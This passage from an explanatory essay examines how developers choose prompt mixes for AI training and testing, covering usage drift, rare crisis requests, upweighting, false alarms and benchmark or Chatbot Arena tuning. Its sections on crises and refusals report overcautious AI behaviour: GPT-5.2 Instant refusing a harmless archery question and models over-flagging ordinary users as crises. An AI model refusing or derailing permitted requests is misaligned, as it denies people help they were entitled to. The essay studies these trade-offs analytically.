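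| Technical help | 12% | 5% | 8.5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% | 19.2% with the row below |
| Self-expression and other | 7% | 11% | 19.2% with the row above |

A prompt set that copied the July 2024 mix would have had 19% of its prompts in the wrong topic a year later. A set of 10,000 would have had 1,200 too many writing prompts and 700 too many for technical help. It would have had 1,000 too few for seeking information and 500 too few for multimedia.

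The effect of an outdated mix depends on how quickly error falls as prompts are added. This comparison assumes that all errors are equally serious, all topics are equally hard, and the old and up-to-date mixes are the same size. If doubling a topic's prompts halves its error (b = 1 in the earlier formula), the old mix gives 48% more error on July 2025's traffic than the up-to-date one. Most of the increase comes from multimedia, which made up only 2% of the old sample. The old mix gives 13% more error if b is 0.5, and only 3% more if b is 0.2. Error seems to fall slowly for reward models, so a year of drift may increase error only slightly for the average user.

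Drift may also have slowed. On the same measure, under 5% of prompts would have changed topic between July 2025 and the newest breakdown. But the topics are broad, and the prompts within practical guidance could change a lot while its share stays at 29%.

A task's share of messages can fall while people use ChatGPT for it more. The number of ChatGPT messages grew more than fivefold in the year to July 2025, so writing messages more than tripled while their share fell by a third. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help lost share because programmers moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT. If so, a company that makes both kinds of product would see technical help lose share in its chat logs even though its users' need for it had grown.

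New features also change the mix of requests. Multimedia's share jumped in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained new image-generation abilities, and stayed higher after the initial rush. Individual users' requests change over time as well. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in four countries and compared the first three active months with the last three for 449 of them. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points overall and increased for 81% of these users. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up as they had at the start. A log from a young product therefore understates the range of tasks the same people will ask for later.

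Usage changes with the date of the sample, even within a year. Personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic (2026) sampled the week of 5 to 12 February for its March edition. Coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% since November, and PPC Land reports that the drop was 12 points in countries where students were on holiday and 5 points where they were in class. A developer who matched prompts to that week would have included less coursework partly because of school holidays.

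A developer with no traffic of its own has to use a public log, which can be even less stable. WildChat, from which HelpSteer3's developers took some of their prompts, records the chats of people who accepted free access in exchange for sharing them. Ma and colleagues tracked its Australian conversations month by month. Writing reached 53.7% in November 2023. Self-expression mostly stayed below 10% through 2024, then reached 60% in June 2025. That month, only about 14% of ChatGPT messages expressed something without asking for anything. The two measures differ, but the gap is so wide that the jump probably reflects who was using WildChat more than how people use chatbots in general. Ma and colleagues warn that the collection may overrepresent certain users.

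Supporters of usage matching can handle drift well by sampling often. OpenAI (2026) plans quarterly updates to its usage data, and Anthropic has replaced its seven-day samples with continuous ones. If ChatGPT's mix of topics kept changing at its 2024–25 pace, a prompt set refreshed every quarter would have at most about 5% of its prompts in the wrong topic.

The developer could also reuse the old judgements. Reweighting 10,000 July 2024 prompts to match the July 2025 mix would give an estimate of the average loss about as precise as one from 7,700 new prompts. But the old judgements compare older models' answers, and they don't cover uses that appeared later.

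### Messages, people and needs

Some people contribute far more conversations to usage logs than others. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the mean was 162 conversations per person and the median was 60. The 530 people with at least 30 conversations spread over a year or more supplied 78% of the conversations, an average of about 300 each, while the other 722 averaged about 60. In a random sample of conversations, the average member of the first group would appear about five times as often as the average member of the second. The participants do paid tasks online, so the figures may not hold for ChatGPT users in general.

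Developers can limit heavy users' share of the prompts by capping how many each person contributes, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. For part of their analysis, Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples from a group of about 130,000 users, one in proportion to how much each person used ChatGPT and one with at most six messages per person. Both methods could fairly be called usage matching, but the first suits a developer who wants the average answer to be good, and the second suits one who wants the average user to be happy.

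As with Llama 3's comparisons, counting messages instead of conversations changes the mix. In the Australian chats, tutoring conversations averaged 3.13 turns and translations 1.35, so an equal number of each would contain 2.3 times as many tutoring turns as translation turns. For their main topic shares, Chatterji and colleagues sampled conversations at random and classified one message from each, so a long tutoring session counts about as much as a one-line translation.

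Requests sent by software are more repetitive than those typed by people. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks made up 33% of Claude's API traffic in February 2026, compared with 19% of conversations on its website. Some of those API requests must come from templates, which led T-Tech to group requests by template before sampling. There seems to be no published figure for the share of Claude's or ChatGPT's traffic that comes from templates.

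Even a log with one entry per person wouldn't show how much each request matters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of 207,049 research-related Claude sessions, and that Anthropic estimated researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it. But the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to results. They may use Claude for analysis because it is good at analysis, in which case the log partly reflects the model's strengths.

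### Requests that people stop making

The most serious objection to using logs as a target is that people who get bad answers to some kind of request may stop sending it. Its share of the log then falls, so a usage-matched prompt set contains less of it and the model has less chance to improve at it. The shortage of instructions in GPT-3's traffic was a version of this problem.

Suppose the hypothetical assistant answers 30% of urgent medical questions badly, and half of the people who get a bad answer never ask such a question again. If no new users arrive, traffic for these questions falls 15% from one sample to the next. A set of 10,000 prompts that starts with 50 of these questions would have 43 after one round, 36 after two, and 22 after five. Sampling more often, the remedy for drift, would make the prompt set reflect this decline sooner.

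The numbers in that argument are invented. Testing it would require checking whether users whose request failed send that kind of request again less often than users whose request succeeded. No such study seems to exist, although the companies have the necessary data. Anthropic began rating the success of each conversation with data from November 2025, and could compare those ratings with what the same people asked later. The published evidence is only indirect.

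The closest evidence comes from Chatterji and colleagues, who compared satisfaction across topics by using a model to check the user's next message for signs of it. Good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one in self-expression, 2.7 to one in technical help and 1.7 to one in multimedia. Self-expression gained share and technical help lost it, as the argument predicts. Requests for information or advice also got better ratings than requests to carry out a task, and their share rose while the share of tasks fell. But multimedia, which had the worst ratio, more than tripled its share because a new feature let users ask for more.

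These ratings also miss the people the argument is about. If a user reads a bad answer and leaves without replying, there is no next message to judge, so the interaction counts as unknown. Topics where people give up without replying could look better than they are.

The Decoder reports that experienced Claude users succeed about four percentage points more often than newcomers, even on the same task. Anthropic attributes this to people getting better with practice. People who got poor results may also have given up, in which case the experienced users in the log would be those for whom Claude already worked.

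Managers made up 23% of the respondents whose usage Anthropic's June survey examined, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Many respondents also named judgement and management as things that AI lacks. Together, these findings fit the idea that people ask for what they expect to work. Anthropic reads the gap as a sign that managers use Claude for other things. A simpler explanation is that much of a manager's job is talking to staff, which leaves little to type into a chat window.

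### Needs that no designer lists

Supporters of usage matching can point out, however, that the people who draw up lists of skills miss a lot. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best historical evidence. Its lead author is not the Ouyang who led the InstructGPT paper. The study compared 94,145 samples from ShareGPT with 2,911 English-language research datasets on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. GPT-4 summarized each user request and then described the task in its own words instead of choosing from a fixed list. The researchers merged the resulting 13,783 descriptions into larger groups. Three graduate students checked 100 of the labels and found none that was plainly wrong.

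Question answering and text classification accounted for more than two thirds of the datasets. Nearly all the user requests called for freely written text. Over 80% of the datasets took their material from Wikipedia or the news. The study picks out six kinds of request that research had largely neglected or defined differently:

| Kind of request | Share of ShareGPT |
|---|---|
| Analysis | 7.3% |
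| Evaluation | 4% |
| Discussion | 3.8% |
| Advice | 3% |
| Planning | 2.7% |
| Design | 2.5% |

Together they make up about 23%. In one planning request, a parent asked for a route from London to Nice with at most five hours of driving a day and stops to charge an electric car. A developer who had set quotas in 2023 based on the datasets researchers had would probably have had no quota that covered it. Practical guidance, which includes requests like this, is now ChatGPT's largest topic.

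The study has limits as evidence for usage matching. ShareGPT's users chose which chats to upload, and about a fifth of those chats were coding help, while Chatterji and colleagues found that programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages a year or two later. ShareGPT is a poor estimate of each task's share of usage, though it is good evidence that people ask for the neglected tasks. Comparing shares of requests with counts of datasets is also rough, since one dataset may have trained far more models than another. The lists of 2023 came from research that mostly predated chatbots, but a developer who writes a list today can start from several published studies of what people ask.

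Fixed categories can still hide what people use a model for. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella grouped their donated conversations by similarity of meaning, without a preset list, and compared the result with OpenAI's 24 categories. Online earning was one of the largest groups in two of the four countries, and religious questions formed groups of their own. OpenAI's list has no category for either, so both are counted under broader ones. A developer who matches usage by category, as HPSv3's developers did with image prompts, could match the share of practical guidance exactly and still include almost nothing about religion. Sampling the messages directly avoids this, because each need appears in proportion to its share of the log, whether or not anyone has named it.

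The 2023 comparison supports using logs to find out what people need, but not to decide what share of the prompts each need should get. A developer can read the logs to learn what people ask for and then set the shares on other grounds, much as T-Tech chose which skills to train by looking for faults in answers to real requests.

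## Rare requests where errors are costly

The case for upweighting rests on requests that are rare and dangerous to get wrong. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns a crisis, such as a user thinking about suicide, a usage-matched set of 10,000 prompts holds about ten crisis prompts, compared with about 50 medical prompts for the invented assistant. Those ten have to cover users who state their plans openly, users who only hint, and users who insist they are fine. On ChatGPT, crises seem to be rarer than one conversation in 1,000.

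### How rare a crisis is

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often three kinds of conversation occur. The last column of the table uses the message shares to give the expected number of messages of each kind in a random sample of 10,000.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Expected number in 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
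| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 1 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 5 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 3 |

Emotional reliance here means an attachment to the model that crowds out a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Of the two figures for suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also counts implicit ones.

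A random sample of 10,000 messages would have a 37% chance of containing no sign of psychosis or mania. Yet 0.15% of every 100 million weekly users is 150,000 people.

These estimates are uncertain because OpenAI finds the conversations with an automatic detector, which makes mistakes. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would produce a rate of 0.01% even if nobody had shown any sign of psychosis. OpenAI warns that its figures may change substantially as its methods improve. A developer who wants to match usage exactly therefore can't be sure whether to include one such prompt or none.

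### What retraining changed

OpenAI wrote detailed guides that define good and bad responses to each kind of conversation on these subjects, rather than relying on usage to supply its training material. It asked mental health specialists to review the guides. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the model's answers. OpenAI then retrained ChatGPT's default model and released the new version on 3 October 2025.

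Ordinary traffic would also have made a poor test, because OpenAI would have had to randomly sample about ten million messages to find 1,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. It instead assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each area, chosen because they were likely to draw out a bad response. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the error rates don't represent average traffic.

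The table compares the August and October versions of the model. The third column follows from the first two.

| Area | August score on hard test | October score on hard test | Fall in failures on hard test | Estimated fall in failures in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 80% |

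The hard tests probably exaggerate the gains. If developers pick conversations because the old model failed on them, some of those failures were bad luck, so a new model would do better on them even without better training. The traffic estimates avoid this problem, but they may include the effect of other changes OpenAI made around the same time, such as rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models.

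Clinicians also found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the October model than from GPT-4o, an older model, across the three areas. All three kinds of evidence suggest that targeted training greatly improved answers to requests that make up less than 0.1% of traffic.

These results don't show how large a quota such requests need, because OpenAI did not publish the number or share of sensitive prompts it trained on. The August scores hint at what happens without a deliberate effort. The August model scored 77% on self-harm, which OpenAI had long tested its models on. It scored 27% on psychosis and mania and 50% on emotional reliance, which OpenAI had no tests for when that model launched. The tests may differ in difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

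### Emergencies among health questions

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is an example of choosing test cases by importance and difficulty. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria for grading the answers. *Medmarks* (2026) describes how OpenAI produced the conversations. Physicians listed types of situation, and a language model generated most of the conversations from that list. Others came from physicians' attempts to make models fail and from a collection of common Google searches about health. OpenAI then filtered the conversations for relevance, realism and consistency.

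Only the search questions provide information about what people commonly ask. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* quotes OpenAI describing the HealthBench conversations as realistic and "selected for difficulty". Leading models scored below 32% on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations. A HealthBench score is therefore useful for comparing models on demanding questions, but not for estimating how often ordinary users get bad health advice.

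An average score on a specialized benchmark can hide a larger drop in one area. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a HealthBench score of 54.1%, down from 55.4% for the model's predecessor. The score on one group of criteria, which covers asking for more context before referring someone to care, fell by 10.1%.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product on emergencies. Clinicians wrote 60 descriptions of patients, and the researchers varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department at once.

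In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department, an error doctors call under-triage. But the 64 responses covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and 28 of the 33 errors were about asthma. In 128 other responses about stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health never made this error. It seems to have had trouble with emergencies where the danger depends on how the illness is progressing, rather than with emergencies in general.

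In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer suggests that the errors reflect a shortage of extreme cases in the training data, which would favour quotas. Ramaswamy and colleagues added this to their paper as a possibility, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it. A shortage of emergencies in general can't be the whole explanation, because stroke and meningitis are also extreme cases.

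Some of the measured error came from the test itself. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the original descriptions to six other models. On the same four emergency descriptions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original instructions. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, but was 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten version with a single letter. In every free-text error, the model advised same-day care, which the scoring counted as less urgent than going to the emergency department now. A developer who set a quota based on one such figure could be responding to a fault in the test rather than in the model.

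Newer models still do worse on high-risk cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers 150 responses from each of three models to questions about breathing problems, 50 of them to high-risk cases.

| Model | Under-triage, high-risk cases | Under-triage, other cases |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 | 3 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 | 6 of 100 |
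| Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 | 9 of 100 |

Part of the gap exists because a model can't under-triage someone who needs no care. The developer still has to score these cases separately, because if high-risk cases made up 1% of the questions instead of a third, halving Grok's errors on them would improve its overall rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

### Questions that assume something false

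The idea that a shortage of prompts causes a specific failure goes back at least to InstructGPT, which tended to accept false premises. Ouyang and colleagues tentatively attributed this to too few examples of such prompts in training. But when a prompt assumed that people should eat socks after meditating, the original GPT-3 also accepted the premise, and replied that eating them gave a taste of enlightenment. So preference training probably didn't create the fault, but it also didn't fix it, though it improved many other things.

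Accepting a false premise does little harm in a question about socks, but it is risky when someone asks which antibiotic cures a cold fastest. Antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds, and a model that accepts the premise will recommend one anyway. Ouyang and colleagues proposed adding trick prompts but did not test this, so InstructGPT shows that a skill can fail to spread from common prompts to rare ones, but not that a quota would have fixed the problem.

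### Seeing crises everywhere

Upweighting can also teach a model to overreact. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are real crises, and the model recognizes 90 of them but also treats 1% of the other 99,900 as crises. It would raise about 999 false alarms, and only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms would be right. For half of them to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. OpenAI makes the same point about the detector it uses to find these conversations, comparing it to a medical test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones.

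A large quota for rare requests can raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose the sentence "I can't do this any more" appears in 5% of crisis conversations and in 0.1% of others, where people are talking about homework or a bad job. Among the 100,000 conversations, it appears in 5 crises and about 100 others, so about 5% of the conversations containing it are crises. In a training set with 1,000 crisis prompts and 9,000 ordinary ones, it appears in 50 crisis prompts and 9 ordinary ones, so the share is about 85%. If clinicians wrote the crisis prompts and judge the answers knowing what each user meant, the model learns that the sentence nearly always calls for a crisis response.

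The distortion is smaller if the judges see only what the user typed, because they judge the same words the same way wherever they came from. The developer could also restore the real proportions by giving each crisis prompt less weight in training, but that would cancel the upweighting on every other prompt too.

Whether 999 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm they do. If missing a crisis does more than about 11 times as much harm as a false alarm, recognizing 90 crises is worth 999 false alarms. A false alarm does very little harm if the model just asks one kind question, but it does more if the model refuses to help or sends a student complaining about homework to a suicide hotline, and it may then teach people to ignore the warnings. The kind of response that training rewards therefore matters as much as how often the model gives it.

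A model can be both too cautious and not cautious enough, as ChatGPT Health was. Besides under-triaging emergencies, it overstated the urgency in 83 of 128 responses to clearly non-urgent cases, mostly by recommending a routine appointment to people who could have stayed at home. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's crisis-line banner appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts, and less reliably when the patient had a method in mind. Raising the share of emergency prompts would address only one kind of error, and might lead to more unneeded appointments.

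### Refusing harmless requests

Users notice when a model is too cautious. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reports complaints that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or sounded "overly cautious or preachy" on sensitive subjects. When a user asked for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot, GPT-5.2 Instant began with a long account of what it would not help with. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed to help and asked for the weight of the arrow.

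GPT-5.5 Instant also scored lower than its predecessor on one of the tests that upweighting is supposed to improve. OpenAI's standard self-harm test measures how often a model's responses in difficult conversations comply with OpenAI's policies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.836, GPT-5.2 Instant 0.936, GPT-5.3 Instant 0.884, and GPT-5.5 Instant 0.878. The change from 5.3 to 5.5 is not statistically significant.

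The rise and fall fit a trade-off between safety on rare requests and helpfulness on common ones, but they don't prove one. OpenAI changed many things between versions and hasn't said that crisis training caused the needless refusals. It also reports that the score on another test, which simulates long conversations with emotionally dependent users, moved the other way, rising from 0.952 for GPT-5.2 Instant to 0.992 for GPT-5.3 Instant. To isolate the cause, a developer would have to train the same model with several amounts of crisis data and count how often each version refused harmless requests.

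The October 2025 update may have had another drawback, though the evidence is weak. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, the model's accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. These differences are small, and the update may have changed other things besides the model's handling of sensitive conversations.

### Repeating a few examples

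The clearest recent test of whether repeating a few rare examples helps comes from robotics, not language models. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, trained a simulated robot arm to imitate demonstrations of ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The most common task had 46 demonstrations and the rarest had 5.

The researchers drew demonstrations from each task in proportion to the number available raised to the power q, as in the power allocation that survey statisticians use. Lowering q repeats demonstrations from rare tasks more often.

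| Power q | Share of training, most common task | Share of training, rarest task | Success rate over all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original shares) | 30% | 3% | 26.5% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 5% | 25.1% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 6% | 25.1% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 8% | 27.1% |

The success rate fell slightly at first and rose slightly with the strongest repetition, but all the differences are small enough to be chance. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that resampling duplicates data without adding the variety the robot needs to generalize.

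New demonstrations made a large difference. When the researchers trained the arm on a fuller set, with 38 to 47 demonstrations per task, its average success rate was about 52%. Its success rate at moving a bowl to the top of a cabinet rose from 0% with 8 demonstrations to 52% with 47. Some of the gain came from the fuller set being almost three times as large overall. The most common task had 46 demonstrations in both sets, but its success rate rose from 57% to 79%, presumably because the arm learned something from the other tasks.

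A robot copying movements learns differently from a language model trained on people's comparisons of its answers, so the numbers don't apply to the language model, but the reasoning probably does. A model trained on fifty copies of one message from a distressed user mostly learns how to answer that message.

### New prompts, look-alikes and separate tests

The most direct remedy is to write new, varied prompts for the rare situation. Specialists can list the forms it takes, as the physicians did for HealthBench, and people or models can then write many conversations for each form. ChatGPT Health's results suggest which forms need the most prompts. It already handled strokes correctly, so filling a quota with stroke prompts would waste clinicians' time. Prompts about asthma attacks that get worse over several hours would be more useful for training.

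Zhu and colleagues found an easier way to vary the robot's training data. They took the part of a common task in which the arm approaches an object and replaced the object with one from a rare task. They report that training on this data improved performance on the rare tasks, both in simulation and on a real arm. A developer could similarly insert a sign of distress into an ordinary conversation about cooking or tax. This would give the model practice with users who mention a crisis in passing, though clinicians would need to check that the conversations were believable.

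The prompt set also needs harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones. For suicide risk, these might come from a novelist writing a sad scene, a nurse asking about maximum doses, and a programmer who wants to kill a process. Without them, a model can score well on the crisis prompts by reacting to single words. T-Tech similarly reduced needless tool calls by adding requests that no software tool fitted.

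OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to use earlier parts of a conversation to tell a harmless request from a worrying one. The model can then answer a single ambiguous message normally, but more cautiously if the user showed distress an hour earlier. OpenAI also gave the model short summaries of safety concerns from a user's past conversations. On difficult test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for threats to other people. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

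The last remedy is to test the rare case and the ordinary case separately. Adding crisis conversations to a test of ordinary traffic changes what its average means, so one score can't measure both. The two tests also need different sizes. A developer who runs 3,000 ordinary conversations with no false alarms can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.1%. At 0.1%, the 100,000 conversations would still produce 100 false alarms, as many as there are real crises.

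OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 contrasts measurements on live traffic, which show how common a problem is, with offline tests that come closer to a worst case. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant for factual errors on separate sets of typical factual conversations, conversations that users had flagged as wrong, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

Offline and live tests can give different results. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on the offline self-harm tests, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in a trial with live users. The offline test may have been too artificial, or the live trial may have included too few crises to reveal a modest change. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate. A developer who uses both tests needs to decide beforehand which result would stop a release.

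### Who estimates the stakes

The formula for allocating a labelling budget by stakes needs a number for the harm of each error, which the developer usually supplies. OpenAI chose which mental health problems to work on first, and clinicians endorsed the choice. It prioritized psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and because its existing work on suicide already covered the most acute depression. Quotas can only cover risks that someone has identified. OpenAI's standard tests, for example, did not include emotional reliance until October 2025.

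Experts disagree about what a good answer is, let alone how bad a poor one would be. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses in these areas, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors did on everyday requests. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to look again at 15 of the hardest responses in their audit. For only 6 of them, the physician chose a level of urgency that the original test counted as correct.

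The harm an error causes also depends on what the user does next. One reviewer of the ChatGPT Health study argued that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to ask a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that some people will ask anyway, that some follow a model's advice regardless of its quality, and that even rare failures cause harm at a large enough scale. The disagreement depends on how many people with a dangerous asthma attack consult ChatGPT first. Neither side had data on this, and the researchers had no record of how people use the product.

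An uncertain estimate of the stakes matters less for deciding how many prompts to collect than for deciding how the model should answer. A tenfold error in the medical weight made the invented assistant's split only a third worse. The right answer to "I can't do this any more", which signalled a crisis 5% of the time in ordinary traffic, depends much more on the estimate. If missing a crisis is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the model should check on the user whenever the chance of a crisis is above 1%, as it is here. If it is only ten times as bad, the threshold is 9%, and the model should just help with the homework.

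## Benchmarks and leaderboards as targets

Developers rarely publish estimates of how much harm each kind of error does, but they almost always publish benchmark scores, and they can end up basing their quotas on those scores. A developer that sets quotas for coding, mathematics and foreign languages will usually report a score for each when it releases the model. Often the quickest way to raise a score is to fill the matching quota with prompts like those in the test.

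### From skill to test

In 2024, Meta grouped the 21 benchmarks for its finished Llama 3 models into six skills, and each skill has a counterpart in the categories of training data.

| Skill tested | Number of benchmarks | What one of them contains | Matching training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 3 | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | General English, exam-like questions |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 4 | School maths problems (GSM8K) | Reasoning and tools |
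| Code | 5 | Short Python functions to write (HumanEval) | Coding |
| Multilinguality | 2 | School maths problems in several languages (MGSM) | Multilingual |
| Tool use | 4 | Requests that need a call to software (BFCL) | Reasoning and tools |
| Long documents | 3 | A fact hidden in a long text (Needle-in-a-Haystack) | Long documents |

Meta adjusted the mix of its supervised data in each round to raise benchmark scores. This is better evidence that the tests influenced the data than the match between them, since Meta could have drawn both from a list of skills it thought users needed.

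The preference data fits the pattern less well. About 82% of the comparisons were in general English, while the three general benchmarks test exam knowledge and simple instructions, such as writing more than 400 words. None of the 21 benchmarks measures whether a letter reads well or advice is sensible, which Meta relied on human judges to assess.

Llama 3's multilingual data shows how a quota named for a skill can fill up with material that suits one test. Meta normally kept machine-translated text out of its training data because it can sound unnatural and carry cultural assumptions from English. It made an exception for synthetic maths problems, and translated reasoning data became 34.6% of the multilingual supervised examples. Prompts from linguists and native speakers, most of them open-ended and meant to resemble real use, made up about 21%. The translated problems strongly improved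 results on the maths benchmark MGSM, where the largest Llama 3 model scored 91.6% and GPT-4 scored 85.9%.

But when people compared the two models' answers to prompts in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese, Llama 3 did worse than GPT-4. People also respond to tone and length, and the two tests cover partly different languages, so the translated maths can't fully explain the different results. Still, a developer who looked only at MGSM would have thought Llama 3 was the better model for these users.

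Benchmarks also helped Meta find a fault in its data. At first it kept only the coding examples that earlier versions of Llama 3 had given perfect marks for correctness and style. Benchmark scores fell because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts. Meta then revised the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed the filter.

Meta deleted any training prompt that exactly matched one in a benchmark. This removes verbatim copies of test questions but leaves in questions that differ only by a name or a number. For its human evaluation, Meta went further and kept the roughly 7,000 test prompts away from the teams training the models.

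### Tuning the mix automatically

Since Llama 3, researchers have built tools that search for the best mix automatically. *MergeMix* (2026) describes one for mid-training, where the developer must divide 200 billion tokens among maths, code, instruction examples and web text. It predicts the results by merging models instead of training one on every possible mix. Its ranking of the mixes by overall benchmark score had a correlation above 0.9 with the ranking after real training.

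*FastMix* (2026) suggests that tuning a data mix to one kind of test need not narrow the model. The researchers used scores on two maths benchmarks to choose the mix of supervised data for a 7-billion-parameter maths model. Of the mixes they compared, theirs scored highest on two other maths tests, a coding test and GPQA-Diamond, a test of expert-level science. All four tests reward correct answers to hard technical questions, though, so the result doesn't show whether the model also got better at writing or advice.

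In *AutoTrainess* (2026), an AI agent prepares data and trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, to score higher on ArenaHard, a set of difficult questions that visitors sent to Chatbot Arena. With guidance on preparing data, the agent settled on long tasks in polishing prompts, rewriting text and role-play, which resembled ArenaHard in style and content. Without the guidance, the score levelled off much lower. According to the paper, the main benefit came from making the data more like the benchmark, not simply from having more of it.

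Developers also use benchmark scores to decide which individual prompts to admit. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports an experiment that added maths problems whose reference answers might contain errors, then compared training with and without them on AIME 24, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition. The model learned more slowly with the extra problems. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a test this small can distinguish only mixes that differ a lot.

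Small gains from tuning may also be due to chance. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compares a fixed, equal mix of maths, logic and science prompts with three methods that change the shares during reinforcement learning, using 12 random seeds for each. The fixed mix scored 49.00 on average, and the three methods scored 49.16, 49.46 and 49.61. The confidence interval for each method's gain over the fixed mix included zero, although a gain of about one point remains possible for two of them. Most studies that compare mixes, including T-Tech's trials of different ratios, ran each mix only once, so they could not have distinguished a half-point gain from chance.

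Yi-Lightning's developers put users' experience ahead of benchmark scores, and they could cite the model's high rank on Chatbot Arena in support of that choice. But Chatbot Arena is also a leaderboard that developers can train for.

### Training on the Arena's prompts

Chatbot Arena turns its visitors' votes into scores with the same formula that relates a reward model's scores to judges' choices, but it scores models instead of answers. A developer who copies the mix of requests on the site matches the usage of a real population, and that same population's votes decide the developer's rank.

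In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much training on Arena conversations could help. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. The rest came from a private collection covering instruction following, several languages, maths and code. Each run used about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 steps of 128. They then had GPT-4o compare each version's answers to the 500 ArenaHard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B, and tested each version on MMLU.

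| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

With 70% Arena data, the win rate rose by 112% and the model matched Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the improvement came from raising the share to 30%. Each additional ten percentage points of Arena data added about 6.4 points to the win rate up to that share, and about 1.8 points beyond it.

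Repeated questions probably explain little of the model's 26-point rise in win rate on ArenaHard. Singh and colleagues found that about 9% of the Arena's prompts in December 2024 reappeared in the same or nearly the same form in January 2025. If ArenaHard overlapped with the training data to that extent, and the model won every repeated question, its win rate would have risen by less than seven points.

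Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the gains are specific to the Arena and don't carry over to general ability seems too strong, because it rests on a slight fall in the MMLU score. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and a model can become much better at answering ordinary requests without learning any more law or chemistry. The drop was also smaller with 70% Arena data than with 30%, which looks more like variation between runs than harm from the data. Requests from another group of users, such as one company's customers, would have been a better second test.

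A supporter of usage matching could cite the table as a success, since training on requests from the Arena's visitors made the model better at handling such requests. Whether this is overfitting depends on how closely those visitors resemble the users of the developer's product.

The experiment also has limits as evidence about preference data. It used supervised training, with one model per mix and GPT-4o as the judge. The Arena examples presumably differed from the others in their answers as well as their prompts, and GPT-4o's judgments may have favored the style of those answers. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

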